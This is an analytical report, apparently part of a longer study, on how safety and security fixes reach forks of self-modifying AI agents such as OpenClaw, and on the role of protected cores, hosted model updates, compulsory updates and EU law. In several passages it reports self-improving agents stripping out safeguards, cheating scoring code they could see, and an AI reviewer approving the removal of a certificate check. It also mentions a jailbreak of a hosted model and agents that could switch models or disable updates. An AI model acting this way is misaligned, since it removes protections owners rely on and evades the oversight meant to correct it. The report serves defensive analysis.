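Their argument treats human safety standards as a probability distribution over texts, π*, which gives safe texts most of the weight. The state of all the agents after round *t* is Θₜ. In each round, the agents generate texts and train on them. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state, with no new information about π*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

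I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is the amount of information that the agents' state contains about the safety standard. Without outside help, this amount can't increase.

A behaviour that appears in a share *p* of texts is missing from a sample of *N* texts with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the agents refuse a certain rare request in one text out of 1,000, and they train on 1,000 texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no such refusal. Nothing in that round of training would then maintain the behaviour, and Wang, Li and colleagues assume that it fades.

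The theorem alone doesn't prove that safety must decline, because the inequality also allows the information to stay the same. A file that no agent can edit, for example, keeps all its information. The decline comes from the assumption about fading, which is reasonable for models that train on their own output but much less so for a text file or a line of code. The paper's formal conclusion, that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, is also weaker than its headline claim.

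More importantly, a population that receives outside fixes is not isolated. Each fix brings in new information about what people consider safe, so the inequality no longer applies. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend outside checks, regular comparison with a safe version, and rollback. Their argument therefore supports continuing to send fixes and gives no reason to think they must fail.

Their experiments support the idea that safety tends to decay. Over 20 rounds, agents based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, became easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and in the version that retrained its model, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, which they treat as a closed system even though people were prompting many of its agents.

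*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving a self-training system outside feedback. A separate language model reviewed each step and described mistakes without giving the answers. Attacks succeeded less often with the reviewer than without it in all six models tested. For the 8-billion-parameter version of a system called R-Zero, the attack success rate fell from 12.8 to 7.9 per cent.

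The same experiment suggests that safety doesn't always decline without help. Before any self-training, the R-Zero model's attack rate had been 19.2 per cent, so it became harder to attack even without the reviewer, as did two of the other five models. But its rate of resisting shortcuts that had earned rewards in the past fell from 61.0 to 34.1 per cent without the reviewer, and rose to 73.2 per cent with it. Self-training can improve one kind of safety while damaging another, so a test of one fix is weak evidence about the others.

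*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether a self-modifying loop can preserve a safety property without human input.

### Agents that repair themselves

Self-modification could also help fixes spread. An agent that can edit its own code could read an advisory, port the fix and install it within minutes, while its owner might take months. It could also repair a flaw that no maintainer has noticed.

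*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which improvements can pass between separate lines of descent. When one agent fails a task that an agent from another line has solved, it studies a record of the successful attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. This is close to porting a fix between forks. Combined with two other kinds of edit, this method raised one small model's score on a set of programming tasks from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent.

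The system has not been tried on security fixes. An agent starts looking for an improvement when it fails a task, but an agent without the permission check passes all its ordinary tasks, so it has no failure to prompt a search for the fix. Attack tests published with each patch would give self-modifying agents that failure. Hyperagents removed its harmful instruction when it had a test like that.

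Self-written repairs can also cause new damage. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. A separate program replayed earlier tasks and decided which rules to keep. Of the 383 rules it rejected, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed the original failure but broken something that used to work. With this filter, the agents scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only two. The tasks measured general reliability, so the result shows only that self-repair can work when a separate program decides which rules to keep.

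A rough calculation illustrates the effect of that outside check. Under the earlier illustrative adoption curve, in which one owner in ten never updates, 67.5 per cent of copies have a fix after 90 days. If every agent instead installed the fix on the first day but made 50 edits over the same period, with *r* = 0.02 and no checks, only 36 per cent would still have it on day 90, fewer than if they had waited for their owners. With a check after every tenth edit, an average of about 91 per cent would have it.

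### Protected components and tests the agent cannot edit

The most direct protection is to put the fix where the agent can't write. So and colleagues tried this by resetting the safety text after every edit. In four loops where a model could otherwise rewrite the harness freely, the final versions kept all their safeguards and solved more ordinary tasks than did those from any other group of such loops. In the simulated service, protecting just the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe but lowered task success by 5 percentage points.

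Protecting a safeguard's text doesn't fully protect the behaviour it is meant to produce. In one of the four harnesses, a safeguard was still there, but a new tip against "extra profile/account checks" worked against it. A permission check in the harness code is harder to undermine this way, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the shell.

Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, can catch some of what write protection misses. Before deciding whether to release a new version, the system in *AgentDevel* (2026) counts the cases that the old version passed and the new one fails. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers write each test before they build the feature it protects and run the whole set after every change, so the agent's changes must pass tests that the agent did not choose.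 The set had grown to 563 tests by the latest release described.

The agent should also not be able to see the tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, versions that cheated the scoring were more common when the agent could see the code that checked for false claims. AI reviewers are a weaker safeguard. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto unsafe changes. The reviewer first approved turning off the certificate check, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and objected only in the next generation.

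Tests protect only the fixes they cover, and no set of tests covers everything. Tayebati and colleagues replayed at most two protected cases for each new rule, and their design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get round the filter. If a test catches 90 per cent of the edits that would remove a fix, it lowers *r* from 0.02 to 0.002, a large improvement that leaves the fix in 90 per cent of copies after 50 edits.

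OpenClaw could sensibly keep its permission checks, update channel and tests in a small protected core, under a system account that the agent can't use. Maintainers would still need a way to update the core, or old flaws would persist along with the fixes. NanoClaw would be harder to protect because its owners are supposed to let a coding agent rewrite it, so the core would have to be small enough not to get in their way. In both cases, the owner controls the computer and can give the agent access to the protected files at any time.

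## Fixes made in the model instead of the agent's code

A provider can fix a hosted model for every agent that calls it, without any fork's maintainer having to notice, port or install anything.

### Why one change can reach every fork

Each request a harness sends to a provider names a model. A tracking fork in TypeScript and a reimplementation in Rust can use the same model name, and the provider decides which model handles requests for that name. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes the harness layer that lets OpenClaw work with GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models.

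Suppose many of these agents obey commands hidden in web pages. The provider can retrain the model to ignore such commands and release the new version under the existing name. It can also make smaller changes. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which lists three ways Anthropic could limit the model's help with building advanced AI systems: altering the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or training a small add-on to its parameters. The documentation also stated that users would not see when this happened. Ready objected that a developer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused or restricted. An owner whose agent changed after an unannounced safety fix would have the same problem.

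A filter checks requests and outputs without changing the model. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests or outputs and block them. A provider can also suspend the account of an owner who misuses the model, but this does little to help an innocent owner whose agent is faulty. The provider can also retire an old version of the model, so that requests for it fail.

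### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Its letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

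Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. The first failure came at 9.59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. The script tested only one user's access, and others may have lost theirs earlier or later. Still, OpenClaw's January patch spread much more slowly. Eleven days after its release, at most about 22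 per cent of exposed copies had it.

Switching a model off is easier than repairing it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary also confirmed the relaxation of the controls. Some of the delay was spent reviewing the evidence with the government, so the classifier may have taken much less time.

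The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic expects people to find other techniques.

The withdrawal probably didn't make anyone much safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, anyone who wanted to repeat the demonstration could have used another model.

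The withdrawal also showed the risk of depending on one supplier. People the order didn't target lost the model too, and Willison's script got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Agents that requested only Fable 5 would have stopped working, though any that could switch models might have carried on.

Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to make it easy to move work between providers, test fallback models in advance and explore running models locally. Gartner, another advisory firm, warns that a fallback model may differ in quality, safety behaviour and tool use. Forrester's advice is sensible for each company, but it weakens central safety fixes, because an owner who can switch models after a sudden shutdown can also switch to avoid an unwelcome fix.

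### Pinned versions and other providers

Owners can avoid some model changes without leaving the provider. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o and the default could change with each release. An owner who uses the default gets any such change automatically, but can keep the old behaviour by *pinning* a dated version until the provider retires that version.

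Pinning a version is reasonable because a model update can break an agent tuned to the old one. For example, if a harness accepts tool requests only in an exact format, a new version that adds a sentence of explanation could make every request fail. The same paper cites an old case in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions.

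The table shows how each kind of change affects agents that have pinned an older version.

| Provider's action | Effect on pinned agents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the default model | None | May break agents tuned to the old behaviour |
| Filter requests and answers | Protects them if the filter covers their version | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Suspend an account | Cuts off all agents on that account | The owner can open an account elsewhere |
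| Retire the old version | Forces them to move | The owner may choose a model without the fix |

Moving to another provider is easy. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, found that ZeroClaw supports more than 22 model providers, including Ollama, which runs models on the owner's computer. *ROSClaw* (2026), which uses OpenClaw to control robots, reports that an OpenClaw owner can switch providers by changing one setting.

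The agent may also be able to switch models. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a tool in OpenClaw's June 2026 version lets the model switch the current session to another model. There is no evidence that agents have used it to avoid a fix. But if a fix makes tasks fail more often, a self-improving agent could learn to choose a less restricted model, much as the improvement loops in earlier experiments dropped safeguards that lowered their scores.

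### Flaws that a model change cannot repair

A model change can't close an open port or correct a faulty permission check. Retraining the model would not have stopped the token theft in CVE-2026-25253, for example, because that attack went through the owner's browser and the gateway.

ZeroClaw's developers wrote the check that keeps the agent inside permitted folders in three different ways, for reading files, writing files and loading skills. Yu points out that a fix to one may not carry over to the others. A more careful model might ask for forbidden files less often, but an attacker could still exploit any mistake in the three checks.

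In Niu and colleagues' tests, attacks on unmodified OpenClaw succeeded far less often with one model than with another, but malicious plugins succeeded with every model. Model changes are therefore most useful against attacks that rely on persuading the model to do something harmful. If attackers are spreading a known malicious instruction, a model provider could also filter it out within hours, which would give each fork's maintainers time to write a patch.

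### Open-weight models and their descendants

A developer can't directly fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that others can use and modify such a model without its developer's oversight or control. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to find and install it, as with a code patch.

Models are forked too. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, people commonly publish fine-tuned and quantized versions of existing models. *Fine-tuning* trains a model further on a smaller set of examples. *Quantization* stores its parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A fine-tuned model can have its own derivatives, each another step removed from the original developer.

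*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how 1.86 million models descend from one another. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own, so most of the family came from two fine-tuned models that IBM's next release would not change.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. On average, a parent model's page is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives' pages contain wording such as "automatically generated". The maker of a derivative might therefore struggle to tell whether a flaw in the original also affects the derivative. Derivatives whose makers did not name the parent are missing from these family trees.

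Many people don't download models from the original developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads and found a growing group of intermediaries that quantize, adapt and repackage models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. A corrected model would reach many owners only after an intermediary had converted it. An intermediary that does this quickly could also help, because one conversion can serve many owners.

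Some people make derivatives specifically to remove the original model's safety training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 per model. These are counts of repositories, so some may contain the same model. Three accounts published 52 per cent of the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site, which suggests that removing a large distributor is possible. But removal doesn't affect copies on other sites or on people's computers, and the makers of these models would be unlikely to adopt a fix that restored the safety training.

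### How often projects replace their models

No study has measured how often derivatives move to a corrected base model. The nearest evidence concerns programs that use open models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects. Projects changed their set of models in 14.4 per cent of pairs and their set of software libraries in 38.1 per cent.

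Most changes to the models would not have removed a flaw. Of 1,426 changes, 89 per cent added a model, 8 per cent removed one and only 3 per cent replaced one with another. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes, citing an update to the model or related software for just 11.

The study probably undercounts updates, because it doesn't include new versions published under the same model name. Many of the projects are not agents and use older language-processing models. Owners of OpenClaw agents can change models with one setting and may do so more often. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a corrected open-weight model to spread by itself.

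### Fine-tuning and safety training

A derivative can also lose the original's safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of small Llama and Qwen models with the versions the original developers had trained to follow instructions safely. The eight Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.9 percentage points lower on tests of harmful requests. Individual results ranged from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher.

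The average is misleading because the worst of the eight was Meta's base model from before instruction training, which had never had the safety training that the others could lose. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models showed no loss on average. Fine-tuning clearly can damage safety training, but these results don't show that it generally does.

Owners could easily miss the damage if they check only that the model still does its job, or test its safety only in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested hundreds of models trained on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended on the languages used for training and testing, and was largely independent of changes in general ability. In one example, an attack failed in all three runs when training and testing were both in English, and succeeded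 in all three with another combination of languages.

Han and Takahashi also built a repair that works across a family of models. They compared how the original model processes harmful and harmless requests, derived a small change to the parameters from the difference, and applied that change to the derivatives without retraining them. The change raised the Llama models' average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off in general ability and refusals of harmless requests.

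This largely solves the problem of porting within one family, since a single patch fits many derivatives. Owners still have to hear about the patch and attach it, and they can remove it just as easily. The repair also may not survive further fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents tools for finding and repairing this kind of damage, leaves that question open.

### How many agents a provider can reach

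The value of a hosted fix depends on how many agents use the provider's models, and nobody has published that figure for the OpenClaw family. These agents can also run entirely locally. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) tested OpenClaw on one machine with two small open-weight models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which presents a model designed to run agents on the user's device, includes an example of OpenClaw's instructions. Some developers are evidently preparing for local use, but this is little evidence of how common it is.

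Providers could measure part of the answer themselves by counting the accounts that send the sentence "You are a personal assistant running inside OpenClaw", which opens the example in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The count would miss forks that had changed the wording and agents that run entirely on local models.

If a model change can repair a flaw, the fix reaches roughly *s* × *v* of the affected copies, where *s* is the share that use the provider's models and *v* is the share of those that call a version with the fix. Suppose 80 per cent of copies use hosted models and half of those use the provider that makes the fix, so *s* is 40 per cent. If a tenth of those copies are pinned to an older version, *v* is 90 per cent and the fix reaches 36 per cent of all copies. These figures are invented, but they show why a fix from one provider is rarely enough. Covering the other hosted agents would require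 the same fix from every other provider, and agents with local models would still depend on their owners to install it.

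## Compulsory updates

A provider can change a hosted model without asking anyone, but a fix to the harness does nothing until someone installs it on the owner's machine. With a *compulsory update*, the maintainer's software installs the new version without the owner's consent. Few update systems are strictly compulsory, because most let the owner switch updates off. In the formula for reach, compulsory updates raise *i*, the share of owners who install a fix. They don't help a fork's maintainers notice a fix or port it.

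### The steps of a forced update

1. Sign: the maintainers build the new version and sign it with a private key. Each copy holds the matching public key and rejects any file without a valid signature.
2. Stage: the maintainers offer the version to a small share of copies, perhaps 1 per cent, and then to the rest if nothing goes wrong.
3. Install: an updater in each copy downloads the file, stops the program, swaps the files and restarts, without asking the owner.
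4. Check: the updater tests whether the new version starts and does its basic work.
5. Roll back: if the test fails, the updater restores the old version.

OpenClaw has software for all five steps, but owners have to switch on the automatic part. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, each release has a signed record of where the package came from. Under OpenClaw's published settings for its stable channel, the updater waits six hours, then spreads installations over a 12-hour window. If installations were spread evenly and the maintainers withdrew a faulty release two hours into that window, about a sixth of the automatically updated copies would already have it.

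When an update is due, OpenClaw waits for the agent to finish its work and then starts a one-minute countdown. After 15 minutes the update starts even if work remains. An administrator can postpone it once, by an hour. The update permanently ends any open terminal sessions.

OpenClaw's *Updating* also describes a trial run before the switch. The updater starts the new version on a copy of the agent's data while the old version keeps working. If the new version fails after the switch, the updater tries to restore the old one. OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* explains that the updater generally does not do this if the new version has already changed the database format, because the old version might not be able to read the databases.

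A successful rollback gets the agent working again but also brings back the flaw. The health check doesn't call the language model, so it can detect that an agent has started but not that the agent has lost a refusal rule.

### What OpenClaw's owners get by default

OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default and works only when OpenClaw runs as a managed background service. An owner who starts the program in a terminal sees a notice about new versions but has to install them by hand.

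The "long-term support" version that ClawBeat described belongs to one of OpenClaw's extended-stable lines. Maintainers start a new line each month and add security and reliability fixes to it from later releases. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* presents this as a step towards official long-term support, and says maintainers support each line until the next one appears, for at least a month. A month is short for an owner who wants to avoid changes.

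According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, extended-stable also never installs updates automatically. A cautious owner can choose the channel with the fewest changes or have fixes installed automatically, but can't do both. This is unfortunate because a version that changes little is the safest to update without asking the owner.

Turning the updater on by default would not immediately affect existing copies, because their owners would first have to install the version with the new default. Some old updaters are also faulty. The one in version 2026.9.4 can reject an update before any of the new code runs, so no later release can repair it, and the owner has to install the next version by hand. Owners of copies from before July 2026 have to install version 2026.9.5 before the current one.

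NanoClaw avoids part of this problem. The owner still has to start the update process, but it begins by fetching the newest version of its own instructions, according to NanoClaw's *Upgrading*.

### What automatic updating achieves

Web browsers are the clearest comparison. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used the version numbers that browsers sent to Google's servers to measure how many active users had a new release 21 days after it came out. The last column of the table converts these results into half-lives for the adoption curve, assuming that everyone updates eventually.

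| Browser | How it updated | Updated after 21 days | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently | 97% | 4 days |
| Firefox | Automatic download, with a prompt | 85% | 8 days |
| Safari | Through Apple's general updater | 53% | 19 days |
| Opera | The user reinstalled the browser | 24% | 53 days |

The differences are large, and they correspond to how much work each browser left to the user. But the browsers also had different users, and the data are old. The figures also leave out abandoned copies, because a browser that nobody opened sent no requests. The earlier desktop study by Nappa and colleagues also found faster patching in programs that updated automatically.

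Version 4.7.2 of WordPress, a program for running websites, came out on 26 January 2017 and fixed a flaw that let strangers edit pages. WordPress installs such releases automatically by default, and its developers reported that millions of sites had the fix within a couple of hours. They kept the flaw secret until 1 February. Within days of the announcement, attackers had defaced more than a million pages on sites that still lacked the fix.

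That delay protected ordinary sites but would have helped a fork less. Its maintainers could have seen the new code, but they would have learned how urgent it was only at the same time as attackers.

Adoption is slower for whole operating systems. Apple reported that in January 2025, four months after the release of iOS 18, 68 per cent of all active iPhones were running it, as were 76 per cent of those introduced in the previous four years. iPhones can install updates automatically, but a major version is a bigger change than a security patch, and the oldest phones can't run it.

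Nobody has published how many OpenClaw owners use the automatic updater, but a rough calculation shows why the default matters. Suppose that copies that update automatically install every fix within a day, and that the rest follow the earlier illustrative curve, in which the half-life is 45 days and one owner in ten never updates.

| | Day 7 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: 10% of owners turn the updater on | 18% | 71% |
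| Default-on: 10% of owners turn it off | 91% | 97% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first week, when an attacker can use a newly published flaw against the most copies. The shares of owners are invented, and in reality some automatic installations would fail.

### How a fork leaves the system

An updater installs whatever the holder of the signing key publishes at the address it checks. Anyone who forks the code can change both the key and the address, and usually has to, because otherwise the next update would replace the fork with the original program. After that change, the original project can no longer send updates to the fork. Flatcar, a server operating system that began as a fork of CoreOS Container Linux, has its own public update server. Owners of Flatcar machines can also run their own update servers and set a different rollout policy for each group of machines, according to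 Flatcar's *Switching release channels*.

Not all forks in the OpenClaw family have replaced the installer address in OpenClaw's update guide with their own. CoderClaw's *Updating* repeats OpenClaw's instructions almost word for word but gives the address of CoderClaw's installer. The package @gguf/claw includes a copy of OpenClaw's *Updating* with the address unchanged, so a user who followed it would probably install OpenClaw instead of a new version of the fork.

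An owner can just as easily stop receiving OpenClaw's official updates. Someone who runs OpenClaw from a Git copy can switch it to a different repository, and the updater will then take development versions from there. A single setting or environment variable also turns off automatic updates. OpenClaw recommends the variable after a rollback, to stop the updater from immediately reinstalling the version that failed, but an owner who forgets to remove it will miss later fixes too. The main settings are in an ordinary file in the owner's home directory, so a self-modifying agent with access to that file could also turn updates off.

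A compulsory update would have to delete some owners' changes to the code or leave their copies unpatched. When the owner of a modified Git copy switches to the stable channel, OpenClaw installs the standard package, which doesn't include those changes. On the development channel, it rebases the owner's commits onto the new version, which works only if the commits don't conflict with it.

Most of OpenClaw's relatives rely on their owners to start an update:

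- GoClaw and ZeptoClaw, two assistants with similar names, each have an update command that downloads the project's latest release and verifies a checksum, a short code computed from the file. If the checksum comes from the same page as the file, it detects a damaged download but not an attacker who has replaced both.
- PicoClaw's instructions for Android phones tell users to download the latest release file themselves.
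- ClaudeClaw's update instructions, which SkillsMP's *update-claudeclaw* reproduces, closely match an older version of NanoClaw's, with the name changed. The owner starts the update in a coding agent.

ZeroClaw is a partial exception. It is available as a Snap, a type of Linux package, and Snapcraft states that Snaps update automatically. But Snapcraft's *ZeroClaw* page offers only an unstable version that "could break and change often", so owners who want automatic fixes this way also have to accept untested features.

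### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers software in general, but it is the main law that could make automatic updates normal for agents. Companies must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. According to the text reproduced by Danish Standards, those updates must install automatically by default where applicable. Users must also get notice of available updates, an easy way to opt out and the option to postpone.

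The Act therefore requires automatic updates to be on by default, but it does not make installing them compulsory. A company that sold OpenClaw to consumers with the updater switched off would probably not comply once the requirement applies.

Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that this includes products that were on the market before December 2027. The reports could help authorities warn users, but any fix would still have to be installed separately.

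The Act's treatment of open source matters most for agent forks. The Act covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and signs of this include charging for the program or using it as a platform to sell other services. The main duties don't apply to free software whose makers don't monetise it, or to software from a non-profit that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims. People who contribute code to someone else's project are also exempt.

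An *open-source steward* is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The foundation behind OpenClaw is probably one. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities. The requirement for automatic updates applies to manufacturers. NanoCo, which has raised $12 million to provide assistants for teams, looks more like a manufacturer, and so does Tencent, which has a commercial adaptation of OpenClaw.

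Someone who *substantially modifies* a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. A company that removed OpenClaw's permission checks and sold the result would clearly take on these duties. An owner who removes the checks on a private computer has not put anything on the market, so the duties do not apply.

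The European Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. The security consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the guidance confirms that free software is generally outside the Act unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity.

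One of the later duties could help fixes spread between forks. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainers, and must share the code if it has written a fix. Zhu and colleagues found that forks offer few of their changes to the original project, so the duty could make a real difference. But nobody has to tell the maintainers of the component's other forks.

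### Who is liable for an agent that rewrote itself

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can edit its own code. The assistant removes a permission check while speeding up a function, and a stranger then gets it to delete the owner's family photos. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't settle who should pay, because it treats the person who makes a substantial modification as a manufacturer, and an agent is not a legal person.

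The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, is more useful here. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and covers the loss of personal data. A court judging whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The company would therefore find it hard to argue that the assistant was safe on the day it was sold.

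The answer changes with the facts:

- If the company supplied a security update and the owner didn't install it, the company may escape liability or pay less.
- If another company had substantially modified the assistant and resold it, that company would count as the manufacturer.
- If the assistant was free software that nobody supplied commercially, the directive doesn't apply, and the owner would have to rely on national law, such as a claim for negligence.

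How courts will treat self-modification is uncertain because the directive is so new. The hardest cases will probably involve more than one cause, such as an agent that removed a safeguard after its owner installed a skill from a stranger. The rule about missed updates does give companies a reason to deliver fixes automatically, since an owner can't easily miss one that installs itself.

### Faulty updates, hijacked channels and owners' control

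Automatic updating also spreads mistakes quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its protection software on Windows. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many couldn't start properly to download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand.

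CrowdStrike had not released this type of file in stages. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind got it too, because that setting covered only the main program. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of machines first and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed. An automatic rollback also has to work when the new version won't start, so the updater should be separate from the program it updates.

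Faulty updates are a realistic worry for OpenClaw. Its *v2026.8.1* release notes say that users "could sometimes experience instability after updating". According to ArchWiki, a user-written guide for a version of Linux, OpenClaw has new releases almost every day, some of which break existing configurations.

Hurried patching makes such failures more likely because it leaves less time for testing. Staging also helps, but it delays the fix. A sensible compromise is to complete the stages within hours if attackers are already using the flaw, and over days if they are not.

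A hijacked update channel is rarer and potentially much worse. Attackers broke into the company SolarWinds in 2019, and in early 2020 they added malicious code to its network management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Its signature was valid, so checking it would not have helped them. In 2016, the security company Wordfence found a flaw in the server that tells WordPress sites which updates to install. An attacker could have used the flaw to send malicious code to about a quarter of all websites.

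The best protection is to require several independent signers. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, lets a project require a set number of key holders to sign each release. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two of three is about 0.7 per cent. But extra signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack if every signer had approved the same corrupted file. Each signer should therefore build the program from the source code and check that the results match.

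Owners also have a legitimate interest in deciding what runs on their computers, especially when the program has access to their mail and files. A maintainer who can force in a safety fix can also force in advertising or remove a feature. Automatic installation would not have helped the former OpenClaw user who lost hours to broken updates. Separating security fixes from new features, as extended-stable already does, would meet much of this objection. The sensible next step would be to make extended-stable update automatically and let owners opt out.

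### Which forks compulsory updates reach

The table compares what OpenClaw's updater and the Cyber Resilience Act can do for each kind of copy.

| Kind of copy | OpenClaw's updater | Automatic updates under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | Works if the owner turns it on | Required from companies that sell it |
| Privately edited copy | May overwrite the edits or meet a conflict | No duty on the owner |
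| Published tracking fork | Only through the fork's own releases | Required if the fork is commercial |
| Hard fork | No effect | Required if the fork is commercial |
| Reimplementation | No effect | Required if the program is commercial |

Default-on updates would help unmodified copies most, because installation is the main obstacle to fixing them. They could also help a tracking fork, but only if its maintainers merge the fix and deliver it automatically. For hard forks and reimplementations, a commercial maker's duty to fix vulnerabilities matters more than automatic updates, because someone has to write a suitable fix first.

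Neither approach helps much with a private copy that both its owner and its agent have changed. Such a copy has no maintainer covered by the Act, and either the owner or the agent can switch off the updater. NanoClaw encourages every user to have a copy like this, so the owners who could benefit most from automatic fixes may be among the hardest to reach.

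## Making access and compatibility depend on the fix

A fork that has left OpenClaw's update channel still needs skills, hosted models and websites that other people control. Whoever runs these services can set up a *gate*, a rule that refuses service to copies without a given fix. Developers can also make a fix easier to install by building a *stable interface*, a fixed format for requests between two parts of a system, so that an owner can replace one part without changing the other.

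Suppose the permission check from the earlier example ran as a separate program, and every fork sent it shell commands in the same format. An owner could then install a corrected check without changing the fork's customised code, but might never do so. If ClawHub refused downloads to copies with the old check, the owner would have a reason to update it. But a fork with its own built-in check would still need someone to port the fix.

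In the formula for reach, a stable interface mainly raises *f*, the share of forks for which someone ports the fix. A gate raises *n* and *i*, because people who lose access notice the problem and want to solve it. If the gate checks every connection, it can also raise *k*, because an agent that removes the fix loses access again. Android has had both a stable interface and a gate for years.

### How a Linux fix reaches a phone

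Android's *kernel*, the core program that controls the hardware, is a modified version of Linux. A fix for a Linux flaw passes through a chain of forks:

1. Linux developers add the fix to their main version and copy it to older versions with long-term support.
2. Google merges the long-term versions into its Android kernels.
3. A chip maker such as Qualcomm merges Google's changes, then copies them to a separate branch for each chip.
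4. The phone maker adds the fix to the software for each model, and a mobile network may test the result.
5. The owner installs the update.

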